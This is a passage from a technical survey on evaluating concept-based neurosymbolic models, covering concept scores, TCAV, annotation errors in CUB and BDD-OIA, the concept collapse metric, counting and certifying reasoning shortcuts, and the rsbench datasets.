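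Even when the rules are learned, a good matched score is not enough, because the label layer has to use the same matching. Bortolotti and colleagues check this by reordering the annotated concepts to fit the model's outputs and passing them to the label layer. On a task with images of simple 3D objects, a CBM's label F1 was 99% with its own concepts but only 1% with the annotated ones, so its label layer had adapted to the model's bad concepts instead of learning the real rule.

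### Reading concepts out of a black box

An ordinary neural network predicts labels directly from images, so it has no concept outputs to score. Bortolotti and colleagues used Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to include such networks in their benchmark suite.

TCAV starts with a linear probe. The researchers record the network's internal activations h(x), usually from the second-to-last layer, for images with and without a certain concept. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and its weights give a direction v from "absent" to "present". For each new image, they then compute

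$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h(x)} \cdot v,$$

where f is the network's output. A positive result means that moving the activations slightly in the direction of the concept would increase the output. The researchers then count the concept as present.

Scoring concepts with a linear classifier can misjudge a network that represents a concept nonlinearly. For example, it might represent "pedestrian present" by activating exactly one of two internal units. Later layers could use this information, but no straight line separates the images with pedestrians from those without. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that TCAV can go wrong even when the linear classifier does well on new images. TCAV can then make the network's concepts look worse than they are.

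The gradient test also measures how much a concept influences the score, not whether the concept is present in the image. If only a linear layer separates h from the raw score for "stop", the gradient is that layer's weights for "stop", which are the same for every image. The test would then give the same list of concepts for every image in which it examined the "stop" score, including images with no pedestrian or red light.

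On the version of digit addition with only even or only odd pairs, an ordinary network had a concept F1 of 7% by this method. The network may never have learned the digits, or TCAV may have failed to find them. The score isn't directly comparable with that of a model that outputs its concepts.

### When the annotations are wrong

A concept score measures agreement with annotators, who make mistakes. In BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found many images that are labeled as allowing a left turn, but where all the concepts that could permit one are annotated as absent. The rules require at least one of these concepts to be present, such as a left-turn lane or a green light for turning left.

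Every version of DPL, including those trained on concept annotations, learned to predict that these concepts were absent. More annotations of the same kind would only have reinforced the error. The scores for these concepts are also unreliable, because a model that correctly detects the left-turn lane gets a lower score.

Researchers can look for errors in the concept annotations before training by applying the rules to the annotated concepts and checking whether they give the annotated label. This only catches mistakes that change the label. If an annotator marks a pedestrian as a red light, the check will miss it because the rules give "stop" for both. A model that confuses the two would also still predict the correct label.

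### Two sets of annotations for the same birds

The choice of annotations can matter more than the choice of model. CUB, the standard dataset for concept bottleneck models, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present, such as a curved beak or a yellow wing. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same annotations. Most later work uses this version.

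Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species annotations with the original annotations for each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises to just 84% when the worker was certain, so careless guesses explain little of the disagreement. The annotations may differ because a bird's legs are hidden in a photograph, or because a female lacks the colours that most photographs of the species show.

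The researchers then scored an ordinary CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM) against both sets. A CEM represents each concept with a vector as well as a score.

| Model | Annotations used in training | Accuracy against species annotations | Accuracy against photograph annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Species | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CBM | Species | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CEM | Photograph | 84.1% | 79.8% |
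| CBM | Photograph | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The first two models score almost 14 points lower against the photograph annotations, although their predictions are the same. A model that reproduced the species annotations perfectly would score about 82% against the photograph annotations, so 81% is roughly the score to expect from a model that had learned the species annotations well. Such a model could recognise the species and look up the 112 answers in a table, which would give it a concept accuracy of 100% against the species annotations without detecting any attributes.

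Saralajew and colleagues call the two sets "substantially consistent", because models trained on one still score around 80% on the other. But the CBM trained on photograph annotations has an AUC of only 64%. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 50%. Another of their models, which judges each concept from small patches of the image, has an accuracy of 74.8%, lower than the CBM's, but a higher AUC of 70.2%, so which of the two has the better concepts depends on the metric.

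The photograph annotations can also be wrong. In one example, a worker recorded features of the body and tail although only the head was visible. When scored against the photograph annotations, models trained on them do slightly worse than models trained on the species annotations, which suggests that the photograph annotations contain a lot of noise.

Still, there is independent evidence that the species annotations lead models to rely on the wrong part of the image. When the patch-based model was trained on them, its strongest evidence for a head concept was near the correct part in 80% of cases, but for body concepts in only 18%. It often used the head instead, because a bird's head is a good clue to its species. Training on the photograph annotations changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

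The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept referred to. The CEM's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Its concept accuracy of 95% evidently doesn't mean that its score for a curved beak depends on the beak in the image.

### Does the label layer use the concepts?

Good concepts in a CBM do little to explain its predictions if the label layer ignores them. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict the species from the CEM's concept scores alone. It got 69.7% right, compared with 76.9% for the full model, which suggests that some information about the species bypasses the scores a user can see.

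Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the label layer might respond only to how many concepts are present, regardless of which ones. They gave trained label layers the annotated concepts of CUB images, and the layers identified 98–100% of the species. Then they shuffled the concepts, so that the value for "yellow wing" might go into the input for "curved beak". Accuracy fell to about 0.5%, the rate for random guessing among 200 species. It fell just as far when they kept each concept in its place but shuffled its values between images.

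The label layers depend on which concepts are present. But the test doesn't evaluate the concept extractor, because it used annotations in place of the extractor's predictions. The test is also easy to pass on CUB, where the annotations nearly identify each species, so any layer that has learned which annotations go with which species will misclassify images when the annotations are scrambled.

A second test by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez does involve the extractor. They trained several CBMs separately and combined one model's concept extractor with another's label layer. If both models use the concepts the same way, the combination should still work.

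The first test used artificial images of coloured shapes, with ten yes-or-no concepts and five possible labels. When concept annotations had very little weight in training, the original models got 99.6% of labels right, but the swapped combinations got only 20.5%, about the same as guessing. The extractors' outputs matched 51.6% of the annotations. Each image has exactly four of the ten concepts, so marking every concept absent would have matched 60%. When concept annotations had full weight, the swapped combinations got every label right and the extractors' outputs matched 98.5% of the annotations.

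On CUB, with full weight on the concept annotations, swapping extractors lowered average label accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez concluded that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable. This is compatible with the less favourable findings of Saralajew and colleagues. Two extractors that both infer the beak from the species will agree with each other and with the species annotations, so swapping them will not lower label accuracy, even if neither uses the part of the image that shows the beak.

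## What does concept collapse measure, and what does it miss?

A model can solve a task with fewer concept values than the task contains. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a version of digit addition in which the two digits are either both even or both odd, and it learned a shortcut that used only three of the ten digits. Such a model's confusion matrix has seven empty columns, and concept collapse summarizes this pattern as a single number.

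Bortolotti and colleagues proposed the measure in *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), the paper that presents their benchmark suite, *rsbench*. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Cls}(C) = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

Here p is the number of different concept values that the model predicts on the test set, and m is the number of different values in the annotations and predictions combined. A model that predicts every value scores 0, and higher scores are worse. If all ten digits occur in the test set, the three-digit model has a collapse of 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

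### Collapse in the two-sum example

The three wrong mappings from the two-sum example show what the formula does. The test set contains the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Mapping | Predicted values | p | m | Collapse | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0% |
| C | 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 50% |

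Mapping A gets every digit wrong but has the same collapse as a perfect model. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues give a simpler case, a model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, and warn that collapse cannot detect all reasoning shortcuts. The formula depends only on which values occur among the annotations and which occur among the predictions, so randomly shuffling the annotations among the test images would not change the score.

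Mapping B has the opposite problem. It gives each digit its own output, so nothing has collapsed in the ordinary sense, but its score is almost as high as that of mapping C, which merges 3 and 4. B's score is high because it predicts 1 and 6, which are not in the test set. These two digits raise p and m equally, while 2 and 5 still count in m although B never predicts them.

Changing the denominator would fix B's score but create other problems. If m counted only the four annotated values, A and B would both score 0 and C would score 0.25, which ranks them better as a measure of merging. However, a model that predicted all ten digits would then score 1 − 10/4 = −1.5. If m were always 10, even the intended mapping would score 0.60. The problem with B disappears when the test set contains every value the model can output, as in most digit benchmarks.

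High collapse does guarantee bad concepts. A value that the model never predicts has an F1 of 0, so if macro F1 covers the same m values, it can be at most p/m:

$$F_1(C) \le 1 - \mathrm{Cls}(C)$$

A collapse of 0.70 therefore limits concept F1 to 0.30. A collapse of 0 limits it to 1, which is no limit at all.

### One stray prediction per value

The formula weights every predicted value equally, whether the model predicts it once or a thousand times. Suppose the test set has 100 images of each of the four digits, and a model with mapping C reads one image of a 2 as "2" and one image of a 3 as "3". It now predicts each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at least once, so p = m = 5 and its collapse falls from 0.40 to 0, even though its other 398 predictions are unchanged.

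This matters more on larger test sets, where almost any network will produce a few odd predictions. A model that classifies 5,991 of 6,000 images as a 4 and predicts each of the other nine digits once has a collapse of 0. Without those nine predictions, its collapse would be 0.90.

Two changes, neither in the published formula, would make the score less fragile. The figures below are calculations for mapping C, not experimental results.

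The simpler change is to add a threshold and ignore any value that makes up less than, say, 1% of predictions. The two stray readings each account for 0.25%, so collapse goes back to 0.40. But a threshold also ignores values that are rare in reality. If only one image in 200 shows a certain traffic sign, the metric would treat that sign as never predicted, even if the model detects it perfectly.

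The other change replaces p with an effective number of values based on entropy, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big)$$

Here q_j is the share of predictions with value j. When a model uses four values equally often, the effective number is 4, and values it rarely uses add little. For mapping C the effective number is 2.83, which gives a collapse of 0.43. The two stray readings lower the collapse only to 0.42.

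Entropy can make collapse look high when a concept is rare, even if the detector is perfect. If 2% of images contain a pedestrian, a perfect detector has an effective number of 1.10 values out of 2, so its collapse would be 0.45. Dividing by the effective number of values in the annotations, instead of by m, corrects this. The perfect detector then scores 0, as do mappings A and B, and mapping C scores 0.29. But no version based only on how often each value occurs can detect the swaps in mapping A.

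### Where collapse and F1 disagree

In practice, concept accuracy often rises as collapse falls. In an experiment from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), LTN compared each input digit with one labelled example of each digit class. On the even-or-odd version of addition, this raised concept accuracy from 13% to 95% and reduced collapse from 80% to 0%.

Collapse and concept F1 also agree on the most extreme results in the 2025 paper by Bortolotti and colleagues, where one task was to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. Two models that learned the rule together with the concepts had a collapse of 0.80, meaning they used two of the ten digits, and a concept F1 of 0.07. A model would get these scores if it read all even digits as one value and all odd digits as another, which is enough to predict the label. After its outputs were matched to digit names, it would read two digits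 correctly, for an accuracy of 20% and a macro F1 of 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues take such results as a sign of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits.

Less extreme models are harder to rank. The table compares two pairs of models from the same paper, all with a label F1 of 0.99. BEARS is an ensemble method that combines several concept extractors, here with a learned rule.

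| Task | Model | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even sum | DPL | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Odd or even sum | BEARS | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Simple 3D objects | DPL | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Simple 3D objects | CBM | 0.19 | 0.35 |

On both tasks, the model with less collapse has the lower concept F1. BEARS may show less collapse partly because it is an ensemble, since extractors that each use a few digits can together use many.

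A fifth model, a self-explaining network that also has to reconstruct the image from its concepts, got only 53% of the digits right on the odd-or-even task with a reported collapse of 0.01. (The true figure is probably zero, because an average over five runs with ten digits can only be a multiple of 0.02.)

Some training methods reduce collapse without improving the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar concept predictions for cropped or blurred copies of one image and different predictions for different images. This clearly reduced collapse on the odd-or-even task but did not improve concept F1. Another method, entropy maximisation, trains the network to spread its predictions evenly over the concept values. Marconato and colleagues point out in the survey that this does not make the predictions correct. Lower collapse is poor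 evidence that such a method works, because the method acts almost directly on what collapse measures.

### How much collapse do known shortcuts cause?

The website for *rsbench* lists some of the reasoning shortcuts that its tasks allow, so their collapse can be worked out without training a model. The table covers two shortcuts for addition with only the digits 0 to 4, and one for the even-or-odd version:

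| True digits, in order | Read as | Digits read correctly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 4 | 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 9 | 5, 5, 7, 7, 9, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 |

All three shortcuts merge some digits. Collapse measures this merging but understates how many digits are misread. A reader might take a score of 0.20 to mean that one digit in five is wrong, when three in five are. The last shortcut still uses half of the digits but reads none of them correctly.

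In MNMath, another rsbench task, collapse can miss a shortcut completely. The model takes images of several handwritten digits and predicts the results of a system of equations. For one such system, it can confuse 3s with 4s and still get every result right, but it would then answer 5 for the new sum 2 + 4. If its only error is to swap the two digits, it still predicts both, so its collapse is 0.

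### Many yes-or-no concepts

Measuring collapse on a driving task requires deciding what counts as a concept value. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues set m to 2ᵏ when every combination of k yes-or-no concepts occurs, so each complete concept vector counts as a separate value. BDD-OIA has 2²¹ possible vectors but, according to *rsbench*, only 4,572 test images, which can cover at most about 0.2% of the vectors. If m included all the vectors, even a perfect model would have a collapse of about 0.998.

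Counting only the vectors that occur in the annotations or predictions brings the perfect model's score back to 0, but it makes the score hard to interpret. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 different concept vectors, including 20 with a pedestrian, each of which matches another vector in the set except for the pedestrian. A model that never detects pedestrians but is otherwise perfect predicts 980 different vectors, so its collapse is only 0.02.

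Random mistakes then make the score look better. If the same model also produced 1,000 vectors absent from the annotations, p would be 1,980, m would be 2,000, and collapse would fall to 0.01. This can easily happen with 21 concepts, because a single wrong concept prediction is enough to create a new vector.

Calculating collapse for each concept separately solves part of the problem. The pedestrian concept then has one predicted value out of two and a collapse of 0.50, which is easy to notice. But separate scores can miss concepts that the model has merged. Suppose a model outputs both "pedestrian present" and "red light present" whenever either one is present. Each output is still sometimes true and sometimes false, so each concept has a collapse of 0. Scored as a pair, the two concepts have four combinations in the ground truth but only two in the predictions, for a collapse of 0.50. It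 is therefore better to calculate collapse for small groups of concepts that play similar roles in the rules than for single concepts or all 21 at once.

### When collapse is worth reporting

Collapse is most useful for telling apart models with equally bad F1 scores. Mapping A and a model that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 all as 1 both have a concept F1 of 0. Mapping A has a collapse of 0, and renaming its outputs is enough to correct it. The other model has a collapse of 0.80, and renaming can't correct it because it gives the same output for every digit.

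Stray predictions alone can produce low collapse, so low collapse is not enough to show that renaming would work. Concept accuracy after matching outputs to names is a more direct test, and a few stray predictions hardly change it.

For a single concept with ten values, the confusion matrix shows which columns are empty, which digits have merged and how often each mistake occurs. Collapse is more convenient for comparing dozens of models or runs. In those comparisons, "three of ten digits used" is clearer than a collapse of "0.70", especially when reported with each digit's share of predictions.

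In the survey, Marconato and colleagues list collapse among the measures that need concept annotations, but it needs much less annotation than F1. Anyone who knows that all ten digits occur in the test data can calculate it from the model's predictions, without knowing which digit is in which image.

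## How many wrong concept mappings does a task allow before training?

Concept scores and collapse can only be measured on a trained model. For many tasks, though, researchers can count before training how many concept mappings would give the right label on all the training data. If only the intended mapping does, a model that fits the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts.

### The formula and its assumptions

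Marconato and colleagues introduced the count in the 2023 paper that defined reasoning shortcuts. Write g for a vector of true concept values, α for a concept mapping and β(g) for the label that the rules assign to g. The number of mappings that fit is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\big\}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of mappings that the network could learn, and the sum counts those that get every label right. The count always includes the intended mapping, so the number of shortcuts is N − 1. Some papers report N and others report N − 1.

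The formula assumes that the input determines the concepts. This assumption fails when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, because nobody could recover that concept from the image. The formula also assumes that the concepts determine the label, as two digits determine their sum. This assumption fails when a rule allows either of two labels for the same concepts.

The count covers only deterministic mappings, which always map a given concept vector to the same predicted concepts. A real network might classify some 2s as 2 and others as 4, or split its probability between the two. Marconato and colleagues proved that, under both assumptions, every optimal solution for DPL or the semantic loss is a mixture of optimal deterministic ones. A count of 1 therefore rules out mixed shortcuts too. If the second assumption fails, a mixture of non-optimal deterministic mappings can be optimal, and the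 count does not include it.

LTN doesn't treat mixtures the same way. Suppose a rule requires at least one of two concepts to be present. A model that is certain of exactly one of them fully satisfies the rule, whichever one it is. A model that gives each a probability of one half scores only 0.75 under LTN's usual fuzzy logic. The deterministic solutions are still the same in all three frameworks, so one count applies to all three.

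### Counting for the two sums

In the two-sum example, the training data contain a 2 with a 3, labelled 5, and a 4 with a 5, labelled 9. Six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten add up to 9. The network can combine any of the six with any of the ten, so 60 mappings fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong.

More images of the same pairs would leave the count at 60. New pairs can lower it, but some are much more useful than others:

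| Training sums | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 | 60 |
| The same, plus 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 |
| The same, plus 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus 2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 |
| The same, plus 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 |

Let a be the digit that the network outputs for an image of a 2. The first sum forces it to read 3 as 5 − a, and the new sum forces it to read 4 as 6 − a. It must then read 5 as 9 − (6 − a), which is 3 + a. All four outputs must lie between 0 and 9, so a can be any digit from 0 to 5, which gives the 6 mappings.

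Suppose a model maps 2 to a, 3 to 5 − a and 5 to 3 + a. Adding the example 3 + 5 = 8 to the training set rules out none of these mappings, because (5 − a) + (3 + a) is 8 for every a. Adding 2 + 5 = 7 leaves only the correct mapping, because a + (3 + a) = 7 only when a = 2. Someone who can collect only one more kind of pair could choose it by counting the wrong mappings each would leave.

These figures cover only the four digits that occur in training. The labels don't constrain how the network reads the other six, so counting all ten digits would raise the count from 60 to 60 million. Published counts are comparable only if they treat values missing from training the same way.

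For the simplified driving rule, two mappings still fit when the training set contains every combination of the two concepts, provided each output of the mapping depends on a different concept. One is the intended mapping, and the other swaps pedestrians with red lights.

### Three bits

The count also depends heavily on 𝒜, the set of mappings the network could learn. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrated their counting method with two rules on three bits. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, and AND gives 1 only when all three are.

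Their counts assume that each predicted bit depends on one true bit and that no two depend on the same one. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair predicted bits with true bits. Each predicted bit can then copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 4³ = 64 possibilities for each pairing and 6 × 64 = 384 candidate mappings.

Suppose first that the training data contain all eight combinations of the three true bits. Under XOR, no predicted bit can be constant, because the predicted label would then not depend on one of the true bits. Each predicted bit must copy or flip its true bit, and the number of flips must be even. There is one way to flip none and three ways to flip two, and there are six ways to pair predicted bits with true bits, so 4 × 6 = 24 mappings fit. Under AND, a single flip or constant gives a wrong label for at least one combination, so every predicted bit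 must be a copy. Only the six pairings remain, and five of them put the bits in the wrong order.

Suppose there is only one training example. Two of the four functions turn a given bit into 1 and two turn it into 0, so each of the eight possible outputs comes from 384 / 8 = 48 candidate mappings. Under XOR, four of the eight outputs give the right label, so 192 mappings fit. Under AND, 48 mappings fit if the label is 1, because only the output (1,1,1) gives that label, and 336 fit if the label is 0, because the other seven outputs all give 0.

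Bortolotti and colleagues report the same figures: 24 and 6 with full data, and 192, 48 and 336 with one example. They describe these as numbers of reasoning shortcuts, but each figure includes the intended mapping. The one-example figures also count some functions more than once, because an output that is always 1 is the same function whichever true bit it is paired with. Each group of 48 contains only 34 distinct functions.

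With full data, the count changes as follows for other kinds of network:

| What the network can do | Candidates | Fit XOR | Fit AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn any three bits into any three bits | 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 823,543 |
| Compute each output from a different true bit | 384 | 24 | 6 |
| Compute each output from the bit in the same position | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| Apply one shared function to every bit | 4 | 1 | 1 |

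In the first row, each of the eight true vectors can become any vector with the same label. XOR gives four vectors the label 1 and four the label 0, so every vector has four choices and 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings fit. AND gives seven vectors the label 0 and leaves (1,1,1) on its own, so 7⁷ mappings fit. (A literal reading of the closed form in the appendix by Bortolotti and colleagues gives 4³² for XOR, far more than the 8⁸ mappings that exist.)

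AND is more ambiguous than XOR in the first row but less ambiguous in the second, so it is risky to call one rule more prone to shortcuts than another without describing the network. The network's design matters even more for full digit addition, where about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings fit if the network can read both images together, but only one fits if a single network reads each image separately.

Other remedies also shrink the set of mappings that fit, and Marconato and colleagues derived a version of the formula for several of them. Training on a second task keeps only the mappings that fit both tasks. Concept annotations keep only those that agree with the annotated values. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input from its concepts keeps only mappings that never merge two values. This last result also assumes that the network separates concepts from style, such as handwriting. In the two-sum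 example, requiring reconstruction would lower the count from 60 to 36, so it would help much less than one well-chosen pair.

### Counting with a logic solver

Larger tasks have too many candidate mappings to check one at a time. With k yes-or-no concepts and an unrestricted network, there are (2ᵏ) to the power 2ᵏ candidates, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four concepts. The program *countrss*, which comes with the *rsbench* suite, turns the problem into a logic formula and passes it to a model counter, a solver that counts the ways to make a formula true.

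In the two-sum example, the formula would have 40 true-or-false variables, one for each statement such as "the network reads 2 as 4". One group of conditions requires exactly one of the ten statements about each digit to be true. Another requires the readings to add up to the sums in the training data. For the sum 5, the network must read 2 as 0 and 3 as 5, or 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, or use one of the other four pairs. Each assignment that makes the formula true is one concept mapping, and the counter would return 60.

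For tasks with several different concepts, *countrss* adds variables that specify which true concepts each predicted concept depends on. Users can restrict these variables to match their network, as in the rows of the three-bit table, and can add concept annotations as further conditions. They can therefore change the assumptions by editing a few conditions, whereas they would have to derive a closed formula again.

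The program can count exactly or approximately. Approximate counters typically add random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions, count the few that remain and scale the result back up. An estimate is enough to compare a task with thousands of shortcuts to one with millions. It's less useful when the count is near 1, because the labels guarantee the concepts only if exactly one mapping is possible.

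Bortolotti and colleagues say that *countrss* works on all their tasks except BDD-OIA, which doesn't satisfy the assumptions.

### Certifying that no shortcut exists

Often a developer only needs to know whether the intended mapping is the only one possible, not the exact number of mappings. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues check this by searching for a single counterexample. They write the rules and training sums as conditions on the concept mapping, add a condition that excludes the intended mapping, and use a solver to look for any mapping that remains. If the solver proves that there is none, this certifies that the task is free of shortcuts. They use answer set programming, in which the user describes the conditions a solution must satisfy and the solver finds the solutions.

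A simpler check, which can miss shortcuts, is to swap each pair of concept values and see whether every swap makes some label wrong. Takemura and colleagues proved that a shortcut-free task always passes this check when the mapping has to be one-to-one, but a task with shortcuts can pass it too. Suppose three symbols have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the only rules are that each value is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Any swap breaks a rule, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 satisfies them all.

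A proposed shortcut is quick to check, but proving that a task has none is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. On the benchmark tasks, each search took about half a second or less, though the solver stopped once it had found 10,000 shortcuts. The table gives some of the results, excluding the intended mapping.

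| Task | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Values fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Even-or-odd addition | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The second row shows that a task can be certified as free of shortcuts and still have them. The certification algorithm checks only one-to-one mappings, in which no two true values share an output, so it certifies addition with the digits 0 to 4. But the task has two shortcuts that merge digits, and an ordinary network can learn either. Takemura and colleagues report both columns and present the restriction to one-to-one mappings as a deliberate choice. The first column is the one to use for a network that is free to merge values.

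Even that column depends on limiting the network's outputs to the digits 0 to 4. With ten outputs, the same training sums would allow five shortcuts instead of two.

The last column comes from a repair procedure. It takes one of the shortcuts found, picks an output that is wrong under that shortcut, fixes it to its intended value, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. Fixing an output would mean annotating that concept. Digit tasks need only one or two fixed outputs. The procedure fixed all 21 concepts on BDD-OIA and all 8 on Kandinsky, which amounts to full concept annotation.

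The BDD-OIA result comes from eight examples that Takemura and colleagues wrote by hand to cover the main traffic rules, not from the real training set. More examples could only remove shortcuts, so the real dataset may allow fewer. For Kandinsky, they cut the number of concepts from 18 to 8 to keep the search small.

### Grouping shortcuts by symmetry

A task with thousands of shortcuts may have only a few kinds of failure. Takemura and colleagues group shortcuts by symmetries, which are relabellings of the concept values that turn every valid mapping into another valid mapping. In the example with three symbols, adding 1 to every value (with 0 following 2) is a symmetry that links all three mappings. Annotating one symbol is then enough to identify the right mapping.

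In August 2026, Xu's *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* showed that this definition doesn't fit four of the benchmarks in the earlier evaluation. The definition applies one relabelling to every output, so all outputs must share the same set of values, and there must be as many outputs as values. Digits can meet these conditions, but CLE4EVR has colours, shapes, materials and sizes, and swapping 0 with 1 doesn't mean the same thing for all four.

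The most direct workaround is to number the values of each attribute and relabel the numbers. Xu tried this on the default CLE4EVR rule in *rsbench*, which tests whether two objects match in colour, shape and material. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, 12 combinations satisfy the rule. Apart from leaving everything unchanged, Xu found only one symmetry this way, which swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star together. It links the 12 combinations in six pairs, leaving the other 60 of the 66 possible pairings (90.9%) unlinked.

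This result depends partly on the order in which the shapes are listed. When Xu reordered the list, the symmetry could swap a different pair of shapes, although the rule was the same. The corrected definition relabels each output's values separately. Under this definition, all 12 combinations belong to one group, and the share of unlinked pairings falls from 90.9% to 0%.

The correction changes how researchers should group shortcuts, but it doesn't affect the counting formula or the search for counterexamples, which doesn't use symmetries. Xu does not dispute the published counts. However, the one-to-one count for CLE4EVR, 5,759, is hard to interpret because it depends on how the paper combines four kinds of attribute into a single set of values. The paper doesn't describe the method, and Xu could not reconstruct it.

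### Which mapping, and how bad?

A count of 1 is easy to interpret, but larger counts are much harder. The mappings aren't necessarily equally likely, so a task with two solutions may not give the right concepts half the time. MNIST-AddMul, the task with only three pairs of digits, shows this. Two mappings fit its sums, and 20 fit its products if the network can output any of ten digits.

On the lottery view, the sums should produce better concepts than the products. The semantic loss gave the opposite result, with an average concept F1 of 0% on the sums and 76% on the products. If the two mappings that fit the sums had been equally likely, the chance of all ten runs ending up with the wrong one would have been about one in a thousand. The formula leaves out the network's starting weights, the order of the examples and which functions are easy to learn, all of which can affect the outcome.

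Some of the ambiguity that a task allows may never show up in trained models. Xu trained models on digit arithmetic and looked for individual inputs where the label was right but the digits were wrong. In all 94 cases, the product was 0. Multiplying by 0 gives 0 even if the other digit is misread, so ordinary mistakes would also produce such cases, but Xu estimated that they would account for only about two thirds of them. Twelve other labels also allowed wrong digits under the theory, but no model produced any there. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors shifted from 0 to 7.

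The count also gives every shortcut the same weight. Of the 60 mappings that fit the two sums, 45 get all four digits wrong and 14 get two of them right. The simplified driving rule has only one shortcut, but it would send an ambulance towards a pedestrian. When the list is short enough to print, developers can calculate each mapping's concept accuracy and collapse before training, and check it against the tasks they plan to use the concepts for.

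## Which datasets are built to expose wrong concepts?

Researchers can count the wrong mappings that a task allows, but they have to train models to find out which ones the models learn. The dataset for this needs concept annotations for scoring and explicit rules for counting. It should also allow at least one known shortcut, so that a low concept score has a possible explanation. Researchers also need to control which concept combinations appear in the training data, because adding one combination can remove every shortcut.

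Older datasets meet only some of these conditions. CLEVR, a 2017 collection of rendered 3D scenes, supplies the shape, colour, material and size of every object. A model trained on all of these annotations is unlikely to learn the wrong concepts. CLEVR-Hans adds class rules and misleading correlations, such as a colour that goes with a class in the training images but not in the test images. It tests whether a model relies on spurious features, but reasoning shortcuts can arise without such features. The bird dataset CUB has annotated concepts but no rules for deriving a species from them, so its reasoning shortcuts cannot be counted.

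Full MNIST addition is useful as a control because it has annotations and a rule, but no shortcuts for a network that processes each image separately. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses it as a control, with 54,000 training, 6,000 validation and 10,000 test examples.

Bortolotti and colleagues built *rsbench* for the cases where shortcuts do exist. It contains eight datasets, five of which have fixed sizes:

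| Dataset | Input | Concepts | Training | Validation | Test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half | Two handwritten digits, 0 to 4 | 2 digits | 2,940 | 840 | 420 | 1,080 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two handwritten digits, 0 to 9 | 2 digits | 6,720 | 1,920 | 960 | 5,040 |
| Kand-Logic | Three images of three shapes each | 9 shapes, 9 colours | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
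| BDD-OIA | Dashcam photograph | 21 yes-or-no | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | none |
| SDD-OIA | Rendered traffic scene | 21 yes-or-no | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,000 |

For the other three, MNMath, MNLogic and CLE4EVR, users generate as many examples as they want.

### Sums of handwritten digits

MNAdd-Half contains only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two can only be solved by reading 0 and 1 correctly. The other two allow the task's two shortcuts, one of which is to read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

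The four sums correspond to seven pairs of digits if the order of the images matters. The dataset sizes work out to 420 training examples per pair. The other 18 pairs of these digits are kept for the out-of-distribution test.

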